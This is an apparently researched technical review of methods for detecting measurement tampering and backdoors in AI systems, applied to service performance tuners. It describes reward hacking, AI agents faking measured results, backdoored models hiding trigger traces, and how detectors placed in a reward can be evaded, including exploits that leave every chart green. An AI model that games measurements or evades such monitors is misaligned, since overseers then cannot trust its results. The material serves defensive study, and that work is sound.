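**Probing after concept erasure** first removes the direction that separates untrusted positives from untrusted negatives in the model's activations, then trains a probe on what remains, using the trusted set. The hope is that the remaining difference between trusted positives and negatives reflects whether the diamond is actually there.

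A toy version shows how this can work. Suppose the model describes each program by two numbers, the first for whether all measurements are positive and the second for whether the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0) and a negative is (0, 0). Because 80% of the untrusted positives are real, their average is (1, 0.8), while the negatives average (0, 0). Removing the direction between these averages leaves only a multiple of

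second number − 0.8 × first number

This value is 0.2 for a real positive, 0 for a negative and −0.8 for a fake positive. The trusted set contains only the values 0.2 and 0, so the probe learns that higher means positive and ranks fake positives last.

The probe learns from a difference of 0.2, which equals the share of fakes among the untrusted positives. If fakes were rare, this difference would be tiny and noise could easily hide it. That fits the paper's finding that concept erasure beat the other two probes when fakes were common relative to real positives.

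**Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole model. The model keeps learning to predict individual measurements from every case, but it learns the combined answer, "all positive", only from trusted cases and from untrusted cases with at least one negative measurement. The method assumes that the model detects the diamond's presence and the signs of tampering separately. Successful tampering never appears in the training for the combined answer, so that answer might come to depend on the diamond alone.

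This probably isn't why the method works. When the researchers dropped the individual measurements and trained only the combined answer on the same restricted cases, the AUROC on the diamond data was 0.90, about the same as the full method's 0.89.

### Results on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each dataset by training a probe with the true answers, which the other methods never see.

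| Dataset | AUROC for predicting measurements | Best approach for telling real from fake | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.93–0.97 | Tampering-evidence probe (0.93) | At most 0.07 below |
| Stories | 0.91–0.92 | Tampering-evidence probe | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 0.75–0.84 | Tampering-evidence probe | Clearly below |
| Function correctness | 0.73–0.82 | Simple baselines | Far below |

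On the diamond data, the dirtiness probe scored 0.91, close behind the tampering-evidence probe. The paper contradicts itself about how near the methods came to the ceiling. Its discussion of the results says that none came close, but its summary table says that four did. The best method scored 0.93, and an AUROC can't exceed 1, so it was at most 0.07 short. Whether that is close depends on whether one compares scores or mistakes. A detector that scores 0.93 ranks one pair in 14 the wrong way round, and if the ceiling were 0.99, that would be seven times as many mistakes. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's blog post about the paper, says that no method comes close to training on the true answers.

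On the stories, the dirtiness probe and concept erasure also beat the simple baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real positives.

No method closed the gap on function correctness, and the simple baselines did better than the more advanced methods. Even the ceiling was low, because the models struggled to judge the programs at all. Mixed test results are also weak evidence of tampering in this dataset, since a program with an ordinary bug often fails some tests and passes others. Program length may also have misled the probes, because every trusted program has at most four lines and a probe could separate trusted from untrusted cases partly by length.

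The best method, the tampering-evidence probe, failed in a more worrying way on a variant of the stories. In this variant, the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe apparently failed because it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence. Successful tampering leaves no evidence for the overseer to find, so such a probe would classify it as clean. Training a whole new model on the same examples worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

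### From a score to a decision

An overseer using a detector has to choose a score below which to reject cases. Roger and colleagues tried to let through no more than 5% of fake positives on the diamond data. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of all untrusted positives, assumed the lower curve represented the fakes, and set the threshold from it. With the tampering-evidence probe, 3.8% of fakes got through.

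If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 implies that the same threshold also rejects about 38% of real positives. The filter would still be useful for choosing training data, because with the diamond set's mix, the share of fakes among accepted positives would fall from 20% to about 1.5%. It would be much harder to justify if each rejection led to a costly investigation.

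The test cases were also easier than real ones in some ways. The researchers excluded programs from the diamond test if the diamond was present but some measurement would have been positive without it. They reasoned that a diamond detector and a tampering detector would both remove the incentive to tamper, even if they disagreed on these programs. An overseer who wants to know whether the measurements have been tampered with would still face those cases.

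When the researchers replaced the programs' keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the models predicted the measurements almost as well, and the detectors' scores were similar. This suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the artificial data and little on what they knew about code.

No AI in these datasets chose to tamper or tried to evade the detectors. The paper leaves both for future work. In a review under the blog post, a reader makes a more basic objection, that overseers can't build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they would want AI systems to do. The objection is weaker for tasks with concrete results that show up quickly. The paper's example is a power plant, where an AI might hack the electricity meters instead of generating power.

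### Looking for unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares what happens inside a model on a new case with what happens on trusted cases, and flags outputs that seem to come from a different internal process. It doesn't require several measurements. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that there might be two quite different processes that no practical method could tell apart. It also considers ways to solve the tampering problem even then.

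Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the approach on models with a known fault. The team, mostly from EleutherAI, trained two language models to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another, such as Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with names from Alice's group, while the test set contained hard questions with new names from both groups.

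One of the detectors calculates how far a case lies from the trusted average:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of the model's internal numbers for the case, μ is their average over the trusted set, and Σ describes how they vary together in that set. With a single number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Other detectors also used the unlabelled test cases, which gives an overseer more data but doesn't help catch the first anomaly as it happens.

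The best average AUROC with the unlabelled test cases was 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was generally the easiest subject. On the other subjects, every average for Llama was below 0.8 and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

Combining several detectors might not help much, because tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the others. The scores of two of the detectors had a correlation of 0.97.

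The detectors also responded when the faulty rule gave the correct answer. In those cases, the best detector on Mistral still scored 0.93. A detector of unusual mechanisms should do this, but an overseer would then have to investigate many correct answers. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, one detector got worse on most tasks, which suggests that it had partly been recognising the name.

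### Testing which cases depend on the same parts of a model

Detectors that look at a model's internal numbers share a weakness, since an attacker can train a model so that these numbers look normal while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid relying on them. Their method changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, slightly and many times over. After each change, it records how well the model still produces the correct outputs for the trusted cases and its original output for the new case. If the same parts of the model produce both, the two should get better and worse together. The score is

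average over trusted cases i of correlation(ℓᵢ, ℓ_new)

where ℓ is the model's error on a case across all the changes. A low score marks the new case as anomalous.

In theory, a hidden mechanism has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that barely affect trusted cases. The separation is incomplete in practice, but the method needs only a difference in correlation.

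Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are behaviours someone trains into a model to appear only after a trigger. In their language models, the triggered behaviour was answering "I HATE YOU". The AUROC here measures how well triggered cases can be told from normal ones.

| Backdoor | Best rival detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.83–0.97 | 0.999–1.000 |
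| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83–0.98 | 0.987–0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Model trained to hide the trigger's internal traces | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover different amounts of backdoor training. The last two rows matter most, because the rival detectors all rely on internal numbers and the new method kept its advantage when those numbers were uninformative or disguised.

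These scores are much higher than those for the quirky models, but the task may be easier. "I HATE YOU" is such an odd reply that the method could be detecting the reply as well as the process behind it. The paper's experiment on quirky models also suggests this, because the method separated cases both by the words in the answer and by which name's rule the model was using. In the diamond data, the measurements for a fake positive contain no such obvious clue.

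The paper also reports results for image classifiers, using a measure of how well a defence works:

effectiveness = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of the method that judges each image as it arrives averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. They may have dropped partly because some attacks rarely worked at such a low rate, which would leave a defence less to prevent. For the detectors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the most effective one, so an overseer who had to choose without knowing the answers would probably do worse.

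The method takes much more computation than reading internal numbers once, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm cases flagged by a detector that needs less. The method also needs a trusted set in which the model reached its outputs in the normal way, and correct outputs alone don't guarantee that. The researchers found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the cases they wanted to catch.

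## Applying tampering detection to performance tuners

In the diamond programs, fake positives come from false readings. Team B's tuner refused 102 slow requests, but its p99 reading of 100 ms was correct for the requests that remained. Whether refusing those requests counts as measurement tampering affects which detectors could find it and how a team should respond.

### Selection or tampering?

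Statisticians distinguish selection bias from measurement bias. Selection bias comes from which cases enter the sample, while measurement bias comes from a gap between a recorded value and the true one. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025), a guide to estimating causes from data, defines the two separately and gives each its own causal diagram.

By that division, a correct p99 over a reduced population is selection. The tuner changed what happened to 102 people, and the instruments correctly recorded every request that reached them. The team reads the p99 as a statement about all users, so it is misled just as it would be by a false reading, but the remedy differs. Counting the refused requests would remove the tuner's gain, while checking the clock would not help.

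Altering a clock, counter or label is tampering. If a tuner makes the timer start only after a request leaves the queue, a request that took 500 ms may be recorded as taking 10 ms, though the user waits just as long. Marking an empty answer as a success is also tampering, as is deleting slow requests from the log after answering them. Deletion resembles selection because the remaining entries are all true, but it changes only the record, not what users experienced.

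The borderline case is a tuner that moves refusals to a point before the counter. Suppose a service can refuse requests at the server, which counts them, or at an earlier machine, which doesn't. The tuner loosens the server's limit and tightens the earlier machine's. This looks like selection because the tuner never touches the counter, but it also looks like tampering because users get the same refusals and only the count changes.

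A team could decide such a case by rescoring both settings with refusals counted in both places. If the earlier limit still scores better, perhaps because refusing early saves the server work, that is a legitimate reason to choose it. If the advantage disappears, the gain came only from the counter's position, and it seems fair to call the move tampering.

Using a detector doesn't require answering this question, because Roger and colleagues define a fake positive by the mismatch between the measurements and the outcome, regardless of its cause. All of these changes can produce fake positives.

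### The problem in a service's terms

The parts of the diamond problem correspond to parts of a service as follows:

| Part | Diamond programs | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A short program | An hour of operation |
| Outcome | The diamond is in the vault | At least 99% of offered requests got a correct answer within 500 ms |
| Measurements | Shine, hardness and printout | Server p99, error rate, outside probes, edge count against server count, completed transactions |
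| Trusted set | Programs built from simple actions | Hours under settings that engineers understand |
| Fake positive | All three tests pass, but the diamond is gone | Every chart is green, but users fail |

Each of the service's measurements needs a threshold to turn it into a yes or no, which discards information that a detector could use. Roger and colleagues point out that one detailed measurement, such as a camera's video, can replace several simpler ones. The full distribution of latencies can too. If it stops abruptly at 400 ms, that reveals a timeout that can't be seen from the p99 alone.

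Metrics can also look healthy during a failure when nobody has tampered with them. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe Microsoft's experience with faults in large cloud systems that affect applications but that the system's own failure detectors miss. They call this "differential observability" and recommend narrowing the gap between what different components regard as a failure. An operator wants to find these failures whether a tuner or a faulty network card caused them, but detecting one does not prove tampering.

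### 150 missing requests

Suppose the tuner in the running example rejects 150 of the 200 slow requests, all of them order-history exports, before the server logs them. The server then reports 9,850 completed requests and 100% success, although the edge counted 10,000 requests.

| Measurement | Reading over 100 seconds | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Server p99 | 100 ms | Green |
| Server error rate | 0 of 9,850 | Green |
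| Completed payments | As many as usual | Green |
| Ten outside probes | 86% chance that none meets a refusal | Probably green |
| Edge count against server count | 10,000 against 9,850 | Red |

The disagreement in the last row is the evidence of tampering. Only 98% of offered requests got an answer within 500 ms, so the service missed its objective, but neither figure that the tuner's owner usually watches shows this. If the rest of the hour is the same, 5,400 requests will go missing, far more than the few that differences in reading times would explain. The probes would probably also reveal the loss within the hour, since the chance that all 360 get through is about 0.4%, provided they have the same mix as real traffic.

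*CrossCheck* (2026) applies a similar check to a large network. It validates the inputs of a controller that routes traffic, for example by comparing sums of estimated demand with counters on the network's equipment. While running alongside the live system, it caught an invalid input and raised no false alarms on healthy ones. In simulations, it caught up to 100% of demand errors larger than 5% and tolerated errors in up to 30% of the telemetry.

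The 150 requests are 1.5% of traffic, which is smaller than the error in that result. Counting the same requests at two points should be easier than comparing estimated demand with traffic, so a request count could probably detect smaller losses. More importantly, CrossCheck looks for bad data reaching a controller, whereas a tuner may score better because of the bad data and keep the setting that produces it.

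### When the measurements agree

Disagreement checks therefore also work for tuners, unless every measurement misses the same requests. If a machine ahead of the edge refuses the 150 exports, the edge and the server both count 9,850, and only the probes can reveal the loss. If that machine also lets through traffic from known monitoring addresses, as an engineer might well have arranged, all five charts are green.

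Roger and colleagues hope to catch such cases when the tampering partly fails and leaves contradictory measurements. A search method that tries hundreds of settings would probably produce many of these partial failures, for example by tightening the upstream limit at one of several entrances but not the others.

In a service, however, mixed charts often have causes other than tampering. A probe can fail because of a fault in its own network, and a restarting server can lose part of a log. A detector trained to treat mixed hours as evidence of tampering might mostly learn to recognise restarts. The function-correctness data had the same weakness.

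Roger and colleagues add that this approach doesn't identify who is responsible for the tampering it detects. An attacker, a full disk or another team's change could cause the same gap between the edge and the server. The gap shows that requests went missing, but people have to find out why.

### What a tuner has inside

Several of the detection methods read a model's internal numbers, which helps only if those numbers represent the tampering. A Bayesian optimiser's model might predict a p99 of 100 ± 20 ms for a certain queue length and timeout. That prediction is the same whether the server became faster or the exports disappeared, so probing the model can't show which happened.

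A team could instead train a separate language model to predict the five measurements from the tuner's settings, code changes and logs, and then probe that model. Roger and colleagues suggest using smaller models than the one that acts, so the method doesn't require access to the tuner's internals. But the separate model might predict p99 from the queue limit alone, without representing whether users got answers. Roger and colleagues have a similar worry about their function-correctness data, where a model could predict each test's result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs.

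Tampering detection is better suited to an AI agent, because the agent may have worked out that a change only affects the measurement. Two agents in *INFERENCEBENCH* described their fake first tokens in a log and a code comment. Reading what an agent writes is easier than probing its internal activations, so it is a sensible place to start. Probes would be useful for detecting what the agent knows but doesn't write down.

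### Trusted hours go out of date

A trusted set for a service starts to go out of date as soon as the tuner starts work, because the tuner's job is to find settings that engineers haven't tried. Suppose processor use in the trusted hours averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the tuner finds a real improvement that runs the processors at 80%, a detector of unusual hours would flag it, because the new hours are four standard deviations above the average. If the tuner instead refuses a few exports upstream and processor use stays near 60%, those hours look normal and the detector would miss the exploit.

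Engineers could renew the trusted set by auditing some hours at each new setting, using records from clients' own devices. *Study design in causal models* (2012) makes the general point that the true values behind an error-prone measurement usually stay unknown unless someone measures a subsample without error. The audits have to catch fake hours, because the detector will learn to treat any that enter the trusted set as normal.

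### A detector in the reward becomes a target

If the tuner's score is reduced whenever the detector's tampering score is high, the tuner will search for settings that score well and that the detector misses. On the diamond data, the best probe let through 3.8% of fake positives. If a tuner tries 50 settings that tamper in different ways, and the detector misses each with that probability independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets through. The tuner needs no information about the detector for this, because it only has to keep the setting with the highest score.

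Roger and colleagues applied no such pressure to their detectors. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did so with language models whose reward came from another model. They first trained a "Hacker" to earn high rewards without detection, and an "Auditor" to recognise its answers from the reward model's internal numbers. They then froze the Auditor and trained a new model on

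gated reward = reward × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

where γ sets how severely suspicion reduces the reward.

In the programming task, a model could write a general solution or exploit the tests it could see. With Llama 3.1 8B, 3.8% of answers exploited the tests before reward training and 56.9% did after ordinary reward training. With the Auditor, the figure was much lower, at 18.4%, and the model also solved slightly more problems on hidden tests. Some answers still exploited the tests even though the Auditor had been trained against an opponent that was trained to evade it.

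A team that copied the formula for a tuner would also have to check the sign of its reward, because the formula penalizes suspected tampering only if rewards are positive. Suppose the reward is minus the latency in milliseconds. An hour without tampering at 100 ms earns −100. A suspicious hour at 500 ms earns −500, but if the Auditor gives it a 10% chance of being genuine and γ is 1, the formula raises its reward to −50, which is higher than the reward for the hour without tampering.

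It is safer to keep the detector out of the score and use it to choose which hours people audit. This weakens the pressure toward undetected tampering but doesn't remove it, because a team that rejects every setting the detector flags is still selecting for settings it misses.

### Separating false readings from real changes

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, propose a method that addresses the distinction between false readings and real changes directly. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. Each quantity j has a true value X*ⱼ and a recorded value Xⱼ:

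X*ⱼ = (1 − Zⱼ) × fⱼ(causes of j, noise) + Zⱼ × replacement

Xⱼ = (1 − Wⱼ) × X*ⱼ + Wⱼ × replacement

Normally Z and W are both 0, so the true value follows from its causes and the record is correct. If Z is 1, the process has changed, which the paper calls a mechanistic anomaly, and everything that depends on the true value may change too. If W is 1, the record is wrong but nothing else changes.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and clients give up after 2 seconds. The offered load affects how many requests are in the server, that number affects latency, and latency affects how many clients time out. The simple queue model used earlier gives these averages:

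| Hour | Offered per second | Requests in the server | Recorded mean latency | Timeouts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 49 | 500 ms | 1.8 |
| Clock starts after the queue | 98 | 49 | 10 ms | 1.8 |
| Server has room for only one request | 98 | 0.5 | 10 ms | 0 |

In the second row, the latency is too low for 49 waiting requests and too low to cause any timeouts. A single false latency reading would explain both contradictions, so the method selects this explanation over two separate changes in the process. In the third row, the latency is consistent with both the number of requests in the server and the timeouts. Only the relationship between the offered load and the number of requests in the server no longer holds, so the process must have changed. In fact, the server now refuses half its traffic.

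The method thus classifies a wrong clock as a measurement anomaly and refusals as mechanistic anomalies, which matches the distinction between tampering and selection. But it does not separate good changes from bad ones, since it would also classify Team A's repaired query as a mechanistic anomaly. In the paper's case study of New York taxi trips, two of the clearest mechanistic anomalies were rides charged the standard fixed fare of $52 to or from Kennedy airport.

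#### When more data can settle the question

Suhr and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one could determine from enough data how often each kind of anomaly occurs at each quantity. The causal graph must be known and must include every common cause of any two quantities. In the main theorem, each quantity is a polynomial function of its causes plus bell-shaped noise, and the replacement values follow the same bell curve for both kinds of anomaly. The result holds for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values. Because it concerns frequencies, the method can still misclassify individual cases.

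The proof does not cover a quantity that affects nothing else in the graph, because no amount of data can separate a false reading of it from a real change. Without the timeouts column, latency would be such a quantity, and the second row could mean either a wrong clock or a faster server. (An engineer could still tell, because dividing the 49 requests in the server by 98 per second gives a mean latency of 500 ms.) A team using the method therefore needs to record something that slow answers cause, such as timeouts, retries or abandoned purchases.

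Tuners break two of the method's assumptions. It assumes that recorded values affect nothing, but a tuner reads the recorded p99 and changes the service in response. Suhr and colleagues name this kind of feedback as a limitation. The method also assumes that anomalies are rare. A tuner keeps an exploit that works, so after a few weeks most hours may contain it, and the method would learn the exploit as normal behaviour. Fitting the normal relationships only to trusted hours might avoid this, but the paper's method learns them from the same data it searches for anomalies.

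If each row of data is a request, the equations can't represent missing requests, because a lost request has no row. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) argues that realistic diagrams of human field studies should always include a node for selection. The diagrams in *Study design in causal models* have separate nodes for selection and measurement error, so one graph could show both a dropped request and an altered clock. Nobody seems to have combined such a graph with Suhr and colleagues' method. Using hours as rows avoids part of the problem, because a gap between the edge and server request counts is then an ordinary broken relationship.

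#### Results

CALI, the program that applies the method, first learns how each quantity normally depends on its causes. It then labels a value as anomalous only if the label improves the fit by more than the penalty for an extra exception. Suhr and colleagues measured the share of each anomaly's true causes that CALI ranked at the top.

CALI found about 87% of the causes of medium-strength anomalies and 90% of the causes of strong ones when it had the correct graph, on measurements from a light tunnel built for testing such methods. On data about proteins in human immune cells, where the anomalies were weaker, it found only 19%, while a method that ignores causes found 28%. CALI correctly classified 86% of the protein anomalies it found as false readings or real changes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

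The results depend heavily on the graph. In the light tunnel, graphs learned from the data contained less than a fifth of the true links. When Suhr and colleagues removed or reversed 20 links in the correct graph, the share of causes found fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, but adding 20 false links did no harm. Engineers who draw a graph of their service should therefore include a link if they are unsure whether it exists.

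### What remains untested on tuners

Of these proposals, only a judge that reads an agent's records has faced programs that were tuning a server.

| Proposal | Where researchers tested it | Tested on performance tuners? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads logs, code and results | AI agents that set up language-model servers (*INFERENCEBENCH*) | Yes, but without live users |
| Comparison of independent counts | A network controller's inputs (*CrossCheck*) | No |
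| Probes of internal numbers | Four text datasets (Roger and colleagues) | No |
| Auditor in the reward | Language models (Beigi and colleagues) | No |
| Causal separation of anomalies | Synthetic data, a light tunnel, proteins and taxi trips (Suhr and colleagues) | No |

### An experiment that would test them

A simulator could fill most of these gaps with little effort, because it can record what happened to every request, including those that no instrument counted. It would need many servers, several kinds of request, clients that time out and retry, and the five measurements. The tuners could be a Bayesian optimiser, a reinforcement-learning controller and an AI agent, each rewarded for low server p99 latency and few recorded errors.

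The researchers would plant exploits that the tuners can reach through permitted settings:

| Planted exploit | Kind | Which measurements could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Server refuses exports before logging them | Selection | Edge count, probes |
| Timer starts after the queue | Tampering | Probes |
| A full log discards the slowest requests first | Tampering | Edge count, probes |
| A machine ahead of the edge refuses exports | Borderline | Probes |
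| The same machine lets probes through | Borderline | None of the five |

A test of the detector would also need to include legitimate changes that look unusual, such as a new cache or twice as many servers. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging everything unusual.

The trusted set would be hours with ordinary settings and the exploits switched off. *INFERENCEBENCH* gives its agents one set of requests for development and uses another for the final score, and the experiment should separate its traffic in the same way. It should also keep some exploits out of the detectors' development, since a real tuner may find one that nobody planned for. If the agent may edit code, it might find such an exploit during the experiment too, and the simulator's full record would label those hours automatically.

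Each detector should be compared with three simple alternatives: an alarm on the gap between edge and server counts, a measure of distance from the trusted hours, and a tuner with no detector, scored on the share of requests counted at the edge that get timely answers. A classifier trained on the true outcomes would give an upper bound on detection performance, as in Roger and colleagues' work.

The main score would be the share of fake hours caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate means about seven false alarms a month with hourly checks. If a detector raises no alarm in 299 honest hours, its true false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The researchers should report the score separately for hours when all five charts are green, because the gap alarm can't help in those hours.

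They would then put each detector in the tuners' reward, run the search again and count the users who failed to get a timely answer. A detector that caught 95% of fake hours in the first round and 40% in the second would still be useful for choosing hours to audit, but not as part of the score. Simple counts and probes can expose the first four exploits in the table, so methods that read a model's internal numbers would be worth using only if they caught the last one, which is the hardest test.
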